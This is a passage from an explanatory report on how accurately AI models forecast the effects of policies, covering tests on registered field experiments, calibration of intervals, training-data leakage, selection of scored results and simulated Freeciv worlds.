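| Mean of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

All six models beat both rules. GPT-6 Astra's score was 47% lower than the score from always forecasting zero and 39% lower than the score from forecasting the other papers' mean. But the five best models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. When Vivalt repeated identical requests on a slightly larger set of papers, Fable 5's score changed from 0.0323 to 0.0296, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the table.

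The last column estimates how far the forecasts were from the true effects by subtracting the squared standard error of each result, much as Chetty and colleagues did for their digital twins. Before this correction, GPT-6 Astra's score on these 19 papers was 0.0236, so nearly 40% of its apparent squared error came from noise in the experiments.

Taking the square root of each score converts it back to SD units. The score for always forecasting zero is the average squared effect, so the true effects had a typical (root-mean-square) size of √0.0383, or about 0.20 SD. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was √0.0145, or 0.12 SD. That is much better than always forecasting zero, but it's still about 60% of the typical effect. For an employment rate near 50%, an error of 0.12 SD is 6 percentage points, which is large for a programme that might raise employment by 3 or 4 points. The median error is smaller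 because most forecasts were close and a few were far off.

The models also exaggerated much less than the records of GPT-4 and of people might suggest. Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and results for the 21 newest papers. A slope of 1 would mean that a forecast 0.10 SD higher goes with a result 0.10 SD higher on average. The slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, so someone using these forecasts would need to shrink them only slightly.

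The slopes weight every question equally, though, and three of the 21 papers supply 611 of the 862 questions, so the slopes reflect those three papers more than the other 18. The errors in the table weight every paper equally, which avoids this problem but makes the sample effectively 21 papers rather than 862 forecasts.

No human forecasters answered the same questions, so we don't know whether GPT-6 Astra would beat a panel of economists on these 21 papers. Vivalt points to other evidence that models now forecast better than people. Vivalt also argues that models only need to beat the unaided judgement of a decision-maker who has no experiment to consult, which seems a fair standard.

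### Did the intervals contain the results?

Each model also gave an 80% interval. These intervals contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for five of the models, and 65.3% of the time for GPT-5.1. Allowing for chance differences between papers, only GPT-5.1's rate was clearly different from 80%. There were too few papers to rule out that the other models' rates were a few points too low. Still, most of the models passed this test, and few forecasters of policy effects have ever published probabilities that could be checked this way.

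Vivalt told the models to allow for sampling error, so their intervals are meant to contain the published result rather than the true effect, which is what a minister cares about. A model can be better calibrated about published results than about true effects, because a study's plan usually gives its sample size, which makes the sampling error fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a forecaster's errors about true effects have a standard deviation of 0.12 SD and the experiments' sampling errors have one of 0.095 SD, roughly as in GPT-6 Astra's test. If the forecaster assumes its errors about true effects are only half as large as they are, its 80% intervals for the published results will contain about 65% of them, but its 80% intervals for the true effects would contain only about 48%.

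Vivalt's results for the newer models suggest less overconfidence than that example. Under the same assumptions, with normal errors of equal size on every question, intervals that cover 75% of published results would cover about 71% of true effects. So the five better models may be a little overconfident about the true effects, but probably not badly.

Vivalt also sorted the questions into five groups by interval width and found that wider intervals generally went with larger errors. The invented Adviser B, who gave every job programme the same range, had good coverage but no such pattern. A decision-maker can use this link between width and error, for instance by acting on a forecast when its interval is narrow and paying for a pilot when it is wide.

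This may not contradict the finding that people's confidence went with lower accuracy. That finding seems to come mainly from comparing different forecasters, while Vivalt compares questions answered by the same model. A person who is too sure about everything could still know which of their own forecasts are most likely to be wrong.

The intervals can also change which programme looks best. Someone who is choosing programmes to pilot and can drop the failures may care more about how well a programme could turn out than about its average forecast. When Vivalt ranked the questions by the top of each interval (the 90th percentile) instead of the average forecast, 21% to 40% of the questions in the top tenth changed, depending on the model. Some of those changes will reflect small, noisy studies rather than promising programmes, because noisy studies also have wide intervals.

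### Could the models have seen the results?

Vivalt took several steps to prevent leakage, meaning information about the answer reaching a model before it forecasts. Economists often present findings long before a paper comes out, so restricting each model to papers released after its training data ended isn't enough. Vivalt searched slides, seminar abstracts, companion papers and the press for earlier disclosures, and dropped any paper with even one disclosed result.

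The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers that passed the earlier checks but some for papers that Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that the request works at least some of the time.

A model that had been exposed to a paper's results should forecast that paper suspiciously well. As another check for leakage, Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one at a time, up to half of the sample, and recalculated the models' errors and the benchmark on the remaining papers. Every model still beat the benchmark, the mean of the other papers. This test is severe because it removes accurate forecasts that didn't depend on leakage along with any that did.

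Some plans contained pilot findings or other numbers that could have helped. Without the papers that had them, 16 papers and 235 questions remain, and GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.049 for always forecasting zero. Its advantage is about the same as in the full sample. Some leakage may have slipped through, as Vivalt acknowledges, but it would have to be widespread to explain these results. (Other things can flatter a score, including which studies get registered and finished.)

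Vivalt tried asking the models to start from similar past studies or to consider several scenarios, but neither approach consistently improved their forecasts. The models tended to forecast studies with longer plans more accurately, though the strength of this relation varied. Studies with detailed plans may simply be easier to predict.

A councillor's question is usually much shorter than a registered plan. *Predicting Causal Effects from Natural Language Queries using Structured Representations* (Martinelli, Piriyatamwong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation called Query2Effect. It contains more than 72,000 questions that are linked to descriptions of experiments and vary in how vague, abstract or ambiguous they are. The paper's method first expands a question into a structured description of an experiment, then passes that description to a smaller model trained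 to predict effect sizes.

Training on past effects reduced the absolute error by 27% to 71%, compared with asking general-purpose models directly. The separate first step helped on kinds of questions that the training data didn't cover. This suggests that some of the error in everyday use comes from not knowing exactly which policy the user has in mind, and that an adviser could reduce this error by asking. Models stronger than the general-purpose ones in that comparison may gain less from such training.

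### Questions about published findings

Other tests use studies whose results may well have appeared in the models' training data. These tests show how a model reasons about policies when evidence exists, but they don't measure forecasting.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each conclusion, they wrote one version that reversed the finding and another that stated no relationship. For example, if an experiment had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives would be that vouchers increase it or make no difference. An OpenAI GPT model read a description of the experiment and picked one of the three versions, repeating the choice several times.

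The model was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But hardly any individual conclusion had a success rate near 78%. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. It did particularly poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

That pattern makes it risky to measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. The model was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on 89 conclusions, and it was wrong on 18 of them, or about one in five. A user who took ten identical answers as near-certainty would be badly overconfident.

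Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, found the same rigidity in newer models tested on actual policies. The test covers 40 well-known evaluations of policies and similar changes, chosen partly because they were probably in the models' training data. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were right. Accuracy was 98.7% on the 14 yes-or-no cases and 69.3% on the 26 that asked whether an outcome rose, fell or didn't change significantly.

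Taking a majority vote of the ten answers barely helped. On the harder questions with counter-intuitive findings, it raised accuracy from 69% to 71.9%. If the answers had been independent, each with a 69% chance of being right and errors split evenly between the two wrong options, the vote would have been right about 96% of the time. It fell short of that because the models kept making the same mistakes.

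One of the hardest cases was a famous experiment in which daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and lateness increased. The models predicted this result correctly only 39% of the time. Their accuracy had no detectable relation to how often other researchers had cited a study, so fame alone didn't help the models use what they had probably read.

He attributes the errors mainly to counter-intuitive findings, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the models had to give a direction, they were right on 68.2% of the obvious cases and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones, so the obvious cases weren't easier overall. The people who checked the classification also agreed only modestly about which cases were counter-intuitive. The cases seem to have differed greatly in difficulty, but it is less clear that intuition was the reason.

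The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal.

| Prompt | Right answers when giving a direction |
|---|---|
| Template for listing causes and confounders | 94.0% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 72.0% |
| You are an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| Analysts agree that the policy had no effect | 34.2% |

The last prompt cited an expert consensus that Yanjie He had made up, and it reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. Deferring to experts can be reasonable because a real consensus is evidence, but this one contradicted the published findings, and a model that had learned those findings should have detected the conflict. People who ask for policy advice often include claims about what experts think, as when a minister writes that the Treasury expects no effect.

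The collapse was severe in some models but mild in the best one, GPT-5.2, which gave the right direction 94.3% of the time across the five prompts. Even if it made no errors on the other four prompts, it must have been right at least 71% of the time under the false consensus. The other three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) must then have averaged at most 22% under that prompt, which is worse than guessing. Stronger models have appeared since.

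The 69.3% and Vivalt's scores measure different things, so they don't conflict. Vivalt asked for the size of unpublished effects, while Yanjie He asked for the direction of effects already in the literature. Vivalt also mostly ran the models at very high reasoning effort, which may be why rewording the prompt hardly changed the results. Yanjie He used the default settings, where an instruction to think step by step raised accuracy by 21 points. A model that forecasts well in a research setting can therefore do much worse when a user asks it a leading question and it answers quickly.

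### Forecasting events and platform rules

AI models have their strongest forecasting record on ordinary events, such as elections and economic data releases. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark of such questions called ForecastBench, reported that the best models had likely matched superforecasters, who forecast much better than most people.

A model that forecasts events accurately may still be poorly calibrated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three commercial models with the combined forecasts of users of the forecasting website Metaculus. The models were overconfident when they gave probabilities between 30% and 70%, while the users' combined forecasts were close to perfectly calibrated. Most event questions are also about the level of something, not how a policy would change it.

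A small test on the Chinese social network Weibo comes closer to measuring forecasts of effects. Weibo lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts, and between 2023 and 2025 it made five announcements about the scheme, on matters such as who could contribute and what they could earn. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave four models the text of each policy and data from before it. Each model answered 40 questions about whether four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same after each policy, both in the first two weeks and in the second and third months.

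GPT-6 Astra was right 66.7% of the time, while the other three models scored between 39.2% and 53.3% and twelve people averaged 50.0%. GPT-6 Astra's lead is encouraging but uncertain, because the 40 questions come from only five events and measures such as notes and contributors tend to move together. A pooled human forecast might also have scored higher than the individual average. Simulations guided by the models tracked daily activity poorly, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

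Weibo announced each policy for the whole platform at once, much as a government would, so there was no control group. Fan and colleagues therefore estimated what activity would have been without the change by extending the earlier trend, and counted anything within 20% of that estimate as no change. If the estimate is 100 notes a day and users submit 115, the outcome is scored as "stable". But if activity without the change would really have been 90 a day, the policy raised it by 28%, and a model that correctly forecast an increase is marked wrong.

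## What could make an AI model's scores on experiments misleading?

An AI model can score well on experiments because it has already seen their results. Even if it hasn't, it can look better than it is, depending on which results researchers score, how many separate studies those results come from, and how accurate the results are.

### Leakage from training data

Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date doesn't prevent leakage. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to ignore everything after 2010, and asked it whether American GDP growth exceeded 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were few such quarters to test.

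There is a proof that once a model has seen an outcome, its answers can't show how well it would have forecast that outcome without seeing it. The model may be right because of skill or because it memorized the outcome, and it may be wrong because it is imitating ignorance of the outcome.

High accuracy on old questions is hard to interpret because the model may have seen the material in training, and it can be no better than always giving the same answer. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It correctly predicted whether they passed the House 91.2% of the time and the Senate 92.5% of the time. But so few bills passed that always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time for the House and 94.0% for the Senate. There is better evidence that GPT-4o had seen the descriptions in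 training. Given the first half of each, it completed 344 of them word for word, and it still completed 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction.

A model can also benefit from results it can't recite. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, recalled American unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but GDP growth much less well. Its GDP estimates blended the first published figures with later revisions, and also seemed to draw on data from later quarters, even when the prompt prohibited this. Asking a model whether it remembers a result, as Vivalt did, will therefore miss some leakage.

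Other tests for memory can mistake an accurate forecast for a remembered result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asks a model for a study's effect without giving it the data, and flags the study if the answer is within 0.05 SD of the published result. GPT-6 Astra's median error on Vivalt's new papers was 0.053 SD, so that threshold would flag nearly half of its forecasts even if the model had never seen any of the results.

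*Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the date in the prompt but keeps the economic data the same. In one example, with inflation at 4.2% and interest rates at zero, a model forecasts growth of 3.5% if the date is May 2021 and 0.1% if it is February 2030. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since a forecaster in May 2021 would have known that the economy was reopening after the pandemic.

Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably help either. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, places, numbers and dates from a furniture company's call with investors, GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. Experiments would be even harder to disguise, because a forecaster needs the details that identify them.

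### Results released after the training data ends

The usual way to avoid testing a model on results it has already seen is to use only results that became public after its training data ended. But a model may know about events after its developer's stated cut-off date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When told in a prompt that its cut-off was November, the model gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, since by October the press was already discussing a possible visit. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only events after the model's release.

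Vivalt left almost no gap between GPT-6 Astra's stated cut-off, 30 April 2026, and its test papers, which start in May. However, two older models were tested on the same 21 papers, and their training data ended months before the papers came out, in August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. Their mean squared errors were 0.0226 and 0.0233, close to GPT-6 Astra's 0.0213. An unreliable cut-off therefore probably explains little of GPT-6 Astra's success.

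This comparison can't detect results that circulated long before the paper. Vivalt excluded one study because a preprint about another arm of the same experiment was already public, and another because an earlier programme report had revealed findings on electric-car charging. Searches for such disclosures will miss some.

Missed disclosures could explain GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.0213 if it knew the exact results of about 39% of the papers, or eight of the 21, and did no better on the rest than predicting the mean of the other papers, which scored 0.0348. This estimate assumes that all the papers were equally hard to predict. Fewer leaked papers would be enough if they had unusually large effects.

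A question can also leak information about its answer. One plan in Vivalt's sample, for a study of discrimination in nursing-home admissions, included racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot. Other plans gave less revealing pilot numbers, such as how many people redeemed a coupon. The three papers that supply most of the questions in the newest sample all had pilot findings in their plans. The slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, which suggested that the newer models barely exaggerate, therefore come mostly from forecasts made with pilot numbers available.

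### Leakage through search

Vivalt turned off web search, which prevents models from looking up the results. But an AI adviser in everyday use will probably have search, and it is difficult to test a model with search fairly on past questions. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines' date filters let through pages with wrong dates and old pages with newer material added. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

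In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues prevent models from finding outcomes through search by saving about 10,100 web pages per question when they write it and letting models search only those pages. They still had to exclude Opus 4.7, which had a training cut-off of January 2026 and showed leakage on questions that had resolved by December 2025.

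The strictest approach is to control the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models trained from scratch, each on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. With only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they are far too small to be good policy advisers. Ludwig and colleagues recommend models with published weights or documented training data, and advise against closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That advice would rule out every model that Vivalt tested.

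Two other ways to avoid leakage work with the strongest models. A ministry could test a model on evaluations it has never published, provided the developer doesn't train on what the ministry submits. Researchers could also record forecasts for experiments that are still running and score them when the results arrive. Those results can't have been in the model's training data, but a newer model will often have replaced the one tested by then.

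### Which results get a score

A forecast about an experiment can be scored only if the researchers finish the study and report the result publicly in a form that matches the question. Of the 14,103 questions from Vivalt's plans, 5,307 matched a reported result, 3,171 of those could be converted to SD units, and 1,459, about one in ten of the original questions, passed the remaining checks and were scored.

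Missing results are harmless if they resemble the reported ones, but researchers may leave out outcomes that barely changed. Suppose a plan lists ten outcomes, the true effect is 0.10 SD on four and 0.02 SD on six, and a model forecasts 0.10 SD for all ten.

| Outcomes scored | Model's mean squared error | Always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|
| The four large effects | 0 | 0.0100 |
| All ten | 0.0038 | 0.0042 |

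If the paper reports only the four large effects, the model looks perfect. Across all ten effects, its forecasts are almost twice the average effect and barely more accurate than always predicting zero.

Researchers can check for this problem without the missing results, because a model can forecast every question in the plan. If its forecasts are much larger for the questions that got a score than for those that didn't, the selection probably matters. A better solution is to ask the experimenters for the results they left out.

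The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A test run in 2025 could include this question only if she had already died, so a model could work out the answer from the test's date. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one forecasting dataset were easy for similar reasons. Similarly, information that a test includes only reported outcomes gives a model reason to forecast larger effects.

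The mix of topics matters too. In one set of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, more than half concerned security and defence, mostly from a single database of armed conflicts. An overall average on that set says little about forecasts of economic policy. (Experiments also differ from the policies that governments never try, which is a separate problem.)

### Many questions from few papers

Vivalt's 1,459 questions come from only 36 papers, or about 40 per paper. They cover main outcomes, effects on subgroups and effects at different dates. If a model misjudges how pupils respond to a tutoring scheme, it will probably be wrong about many of that study's results. An unlucky sample can also shift several results at once.

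Let n be the number of questions, m the number per paper, and ρ the correlation between two questions from the same paper in whether the interval contains the result. If all papers have the same number of questions, the effective number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If a forecaster's 80% intervals have a true coverage rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / effective number of results).

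| Correlation within papers | Effective number of questions | Margin of error on an 80% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,459 | ±2 points |
| 0.1 | 295 | ±5 points |
| 0.3 | 113 | ±7 points |
| 1 | 36 | ±13 points |

Asking more questions about the same papers barely helps. With 36 papers and a correlation of 0.3 between scores on questions from the same paper, the effective number of questions can't exceed 36 / 0.3 = 120, however many are asked.

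GPT-6 Astra's score is based on only 21 papers, so its margin of error would be about 10 points if the correlation were 0.3. A measured rate of 80% could then easily belong to a model whose true rate is 70%. These margins are also slightly too narrow, because some papers have far more questions than others.

Accuracy scores have the same weakness. Leaving out a single paper can lower GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.018, so that paper contributes about a fifth of the total. Vivalt also compared the models with a method that predicts each study in an older collection of evaluations from all the others on the same kind of programme and outcome. Adjusted for the older studies' larger effects, that method's error was 0.0352, so GPT-6 Astra's was 40% lower. But when Vivalt allowed for the small number of papers, the difference had a p-value of 0.12, too high to rule out chance.

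Correlated questions can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of many questions about American politics asked before a close election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A forecaster who instead assumes that one candidate will win has an even chance of beating all the honest forecasters and an even chance of doing terribly. The top-scoring model among many is therefore likely to have been partly lucky. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models over several separate periods.

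### Noise that hides overconfidence

Sampling error in the experiments can hide a model's overconfidence. In the earlier example based on GPT-6 Astra's errors, a model's 80% intervals contain about 65% of published results but only about 48% of true effects. The model's mean squared error is 0.0236, of which 0.0145 comes from errors in predicting the true effects and 0.0091 from sampling error.

The model underestimates the size of its errors about true effects by half, so its estimate of their variance is a quarter of the correct value, about 0.0036 instead of 0.0145. It correctly adds 0.0091 for sampling error, for a total variance of 0.0127 instead of 0.0236.

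If the errors are normal, an 80% interval should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast. This model's intervals for the published results extend only

1.28 × √(0.0127 / 0.0236) ≈ 0.94

standard deviations, which gives the 65%. Its intervals for the true effects extend 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 standard deviations, which gives the 48%.

The noisier the studies, the better this hides the problem. The next table keeps the model equally overconfident and changes only the sampling error.

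| Standard deviation of sampling error | Published results inside the 80% intervals | True effects inside the 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.06 SD | 58% | 48% |
| 0.095 SD (as in Vivalt's 19 papers) | 65% | 48% |
| 0.12 SD | 69% | 48% |
| 0.24 SD | 76% | 48% |
| 0.36 SD | 78% | 48% |

When studies are very small, nearly all the uncertainty in their results is sampling error, which a model can calculate from the sample size. Its coverage would then look almost perfect, even if its intervals for the true effects contain fewer than half of them.

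To expose this, researchers can ask the model for a separate interval for the true effect, then compare the variance implied by that interval with the variance that remains after removing sampling error. In the example, the first is 0.0036 and the second is 0.0145. Reporting coverage separately for the largest and most precise studies would also help, and doesn't require the errors to be normal.

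### Errors in the published results

Subtracting sampling error works only if errors average out to zero across studies, which they won't if journals or researchers favour statistically significant results. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and each study has a standard error of 0.08 SD. An estimate then needs to exceed about 0.16 SD to be significant, and estimates above that threshold average about 0.20 SD. If researchers publish only those, a model that forecasts 0.20 SD will look accurate even though its forecast is twice the true effect.

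Exaggerated findings are especially worrying for AI models because the models learn from published studies. If studies of some kind of programme usually exaggerate its effect, a model may learn to do the same and score well for it. Vivalt's sample should suffer less from this than most, since nearly all of its studies are randomised experiments with registered plans. The surest check would be to score forecasts against large replications that researchers have committed to publish whatever the results.

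Copying results into the test introduces further errors. Vivalt had to read some results off graphs, reverse the sign of others and reconstruct some standard deviations, though leaving out the results with reconstructed standard deviations made little difference. If someone records a true result of 0.30 SD as −0.30, a perfect forecast gets a squared error of 0.36, about 17 times GPT-6 Astra's average.

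Mistakes in the recorded results can also make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determined the outcomes of events. If 5% of the recorded results in a test of experiments were so wrong that they fell outside any sensible interval, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain only 76% of the recorded results.

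### What a credible test should report

- The date on which each result first became public in any form, each model's stated cut-off and release date, and what the model could search.
- How accuracy changes with the time between the cut-off and the result.
- How many studies and questions dropped out at each stage and why, with the model's forecasts for the questions that never got a score.
- The number of separate studies, the share of questions from the largest ones, and margins of error that treat each study as a unit.
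- Coverage of published results, and an estimate of coverage for true effects.
- How often a second person, working without the forecasts, disagreed with the recorded result.
- The scores of simple rules on exactly the same questions.

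## What can simulated worlds test that the real one cannot?

In a computer simulation, researchers can try a policy, return to the moment before it began, and see what happens without it. They can also generate new worlds, so the results can't have been in a model's training data. Every question gets an answer, whether or not the answer is interesting enough to publish.

### Rerunning a world

The procedure has five steps:

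1. Run a simulated world for a while and save it.
2. Give the forecaster a report on the world so far.
3. Ask for one forecast with a particular change and one without it.
4. Copy the saved world and make the change in the copy.
5. Run both versions on and score each forecast against its own version.

In a simulation, researchers can observe the same world's outcome both with the policy, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Because they impose the policy regardless of the circumstances, the forecasts are interventional (what happens if the policy is imposed) rather than conditional (what happens given that it was adopted).

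Most simulations involve chance, so a single run of each version isn't enough to measure an effect well. Suppose an event has probability p in a simulated world, and a forecaster gives it probability q. If researchers run the world N times from the same start, with different random numbers, and compare q with the share of runs in which the event happens, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

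If the true probability p is 50% and the forecaster says 70%, the expected score from a single run is 0.29, of which 0.04 is the forecaster's error and 0.25 is luck. Scoring the forecast against the average outcome of 100 runs reduces the luck to 0.0025 and leaves the error at 0.04.

The difference between two single runs includes random variation from both. A change to one copy can also alter how the program uses its random numbers, so the copies may drift apart even if the change has no effect of its own. Researchers can measure this drift by making a trivial placebo change in a third copy.

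### The FOCUS programme

When intelligence analysts review a failure and conclude that a different method would have prevented it, they are making a counterfactual forecast. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* says there had been little research on which ways of making such forecasts are accurate. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran FOCUS to find out. Nobody can rerun history to check these forecasts, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that one team included the researchers Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and some of the superforecasters from an earlier IARPA tournament.

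IARPA credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no accuracy figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, gives some for another team's method. People worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions about simulations such as the board game Stratego. Each person looked at how comparable games had gone, listed at least five causes of the outcome and made a forecast. Teammates then discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

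Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. Including each person's initial forecast as well as the revised one helped most, improving the team's score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people who had followed the method closely improved the score by 0.0052, but giving more weight to people whose teammates were confident in them worsened it by 0.0034.

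Giving more weight to people who were accurate about factual outcomes also made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse, by 0.0019. That fits the argument that accuracy in forecasting observed levels is a poor guide to accuracy in forecasting effects, but the differences are tiny and have no margins of error. The results also don't include a comparison with unaided judgement, so they can't show whether listing causes helped.

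### ForecastBench-Sim

AI models have since taken similar tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight one another. The forecaster gets a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps, and predicts what will happen up to turn 270. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For another 2,310 questions, the forecaster predicts a quantity by giving five percentiles. All of these questions come from 11 worlds, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

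The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so misreading the report explains little of their error. They did much worse at predicting later turns. Across nine models from 2025, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210 turns. Someone who hadn't read the report could score 0.25 by always answering 50%, which is better than the average model did at 150 and 210 turns. The average error on quantities grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns. Ten people also tried the task in a pilot, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

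Lee and colleagues also tried two interventions, which were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. They took each model's forecasts with and without being told about the change, and scored both against what happened in the changed world:

gain = Brier score when not told − Brier score when told.

All nine models had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they made some use of the information. But the gain doesn't measure whether they got the effect right, because it leaves out what happened in the unchanged world. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, and raises this to 60% after learning about the gold. If the civilisation with the gold passes 25 cities, the gain is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. But if it would also have passed 25 cities without the gold, the model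 gets credit for predicting an effect that didn't exist.

A placebo check tested whether conditional wording alone changes a model's forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models, had a Brier score of 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the intervention itself, a switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the intervention and not to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other models' gains, since a forecast can improve when a model learns about a change and still be poor. Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

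The models' percentile forecasts were badly calibrated. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have, so the models' 80% intervals contained at most about half of the outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds, so a forecaster who expected steady growth was usually wrong.

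Across 28 models, the more capable ones forecast quantities more accurately at 30 turns ahead but less accurately at 210 turns, with the rank correlation between capability and accuracy falling from +0.67 to −0.42. Merrill and colleagues trace this to the upper end of the models' forecast ranges. Stronger models were quicker to extrapolate growth, so their 90th percentiles were very high and their scores suffered badly when the growth stopped.

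Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. Two models that are both 90% sure a treasury will exceed 500 gold get the same Brier score on that question, even if one has a 90th percentile of 3,000 gold and the other 50,000. Merrill and colleagues took the percentile forecasts for the four quantities most prone to decline and converted them to yes-or-no forecasts, and the stronger models scored better than the weaker ones.

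### Scoring the effect itself

A larger Freeciv test scores predicted effects directly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as destroying cities or making a civilisation more aggressive. From each saved game they ran an unchanged version, a changed version and a placebo. Their main measure of effect size is

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects).

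A perfect forecaster scores 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If three changes really add 10, 20 and 30 units and a model predicts 30, 50 and 80, its errors total 100 and the effects total 60, so it scores 1 − 100/60, or −0.67, even though it predicted the direction of every effect correctly.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 for the weakest to −0.08 for Claude Opus 5. Ten predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than half the time, but none exceeded 65%. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Because runs differ by chance, Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who understood each change perfectly would score only about 0.39. But chance can't explain the negative scores, because predicting no effect was always an option.

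Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion wouldn't fix this, because the models overestimated some effects and underestimated others. Models that were good at ordinary forecasting also didn't necessarily predict effects well. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at predicting quantities in unchanged worlds, but it got the direction of effects right only 57% of the time.

Simulations can also test whether a model's advice works. Li and colleagues had four models advise the same AI player in 36 worlds, and compared the results with letting the player review its own plan. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the civilisation's score by 1.4 and 1.3 points. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.7, though Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts. A minister would care more about this kind of result than about a Brier score, but four advisers are too few to establish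 a pattern.

### What a game score says about real forecasts

Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between scores on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions and scores on real questions from ForecastBench. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.43 means that the model with the higher game score is also the better real forecaster in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The game therefore measures something related to real forecasting, but its scores don't predict real forecasting skill well enough to be used to choose an adviser.

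Even that relation may come mostly from general ability. An index of general AI capability has a correlation of 0.48 with the Freeciv scores and 0.68 with ForecastBench scores. Holding general capability constant leaves a correlation of roughly

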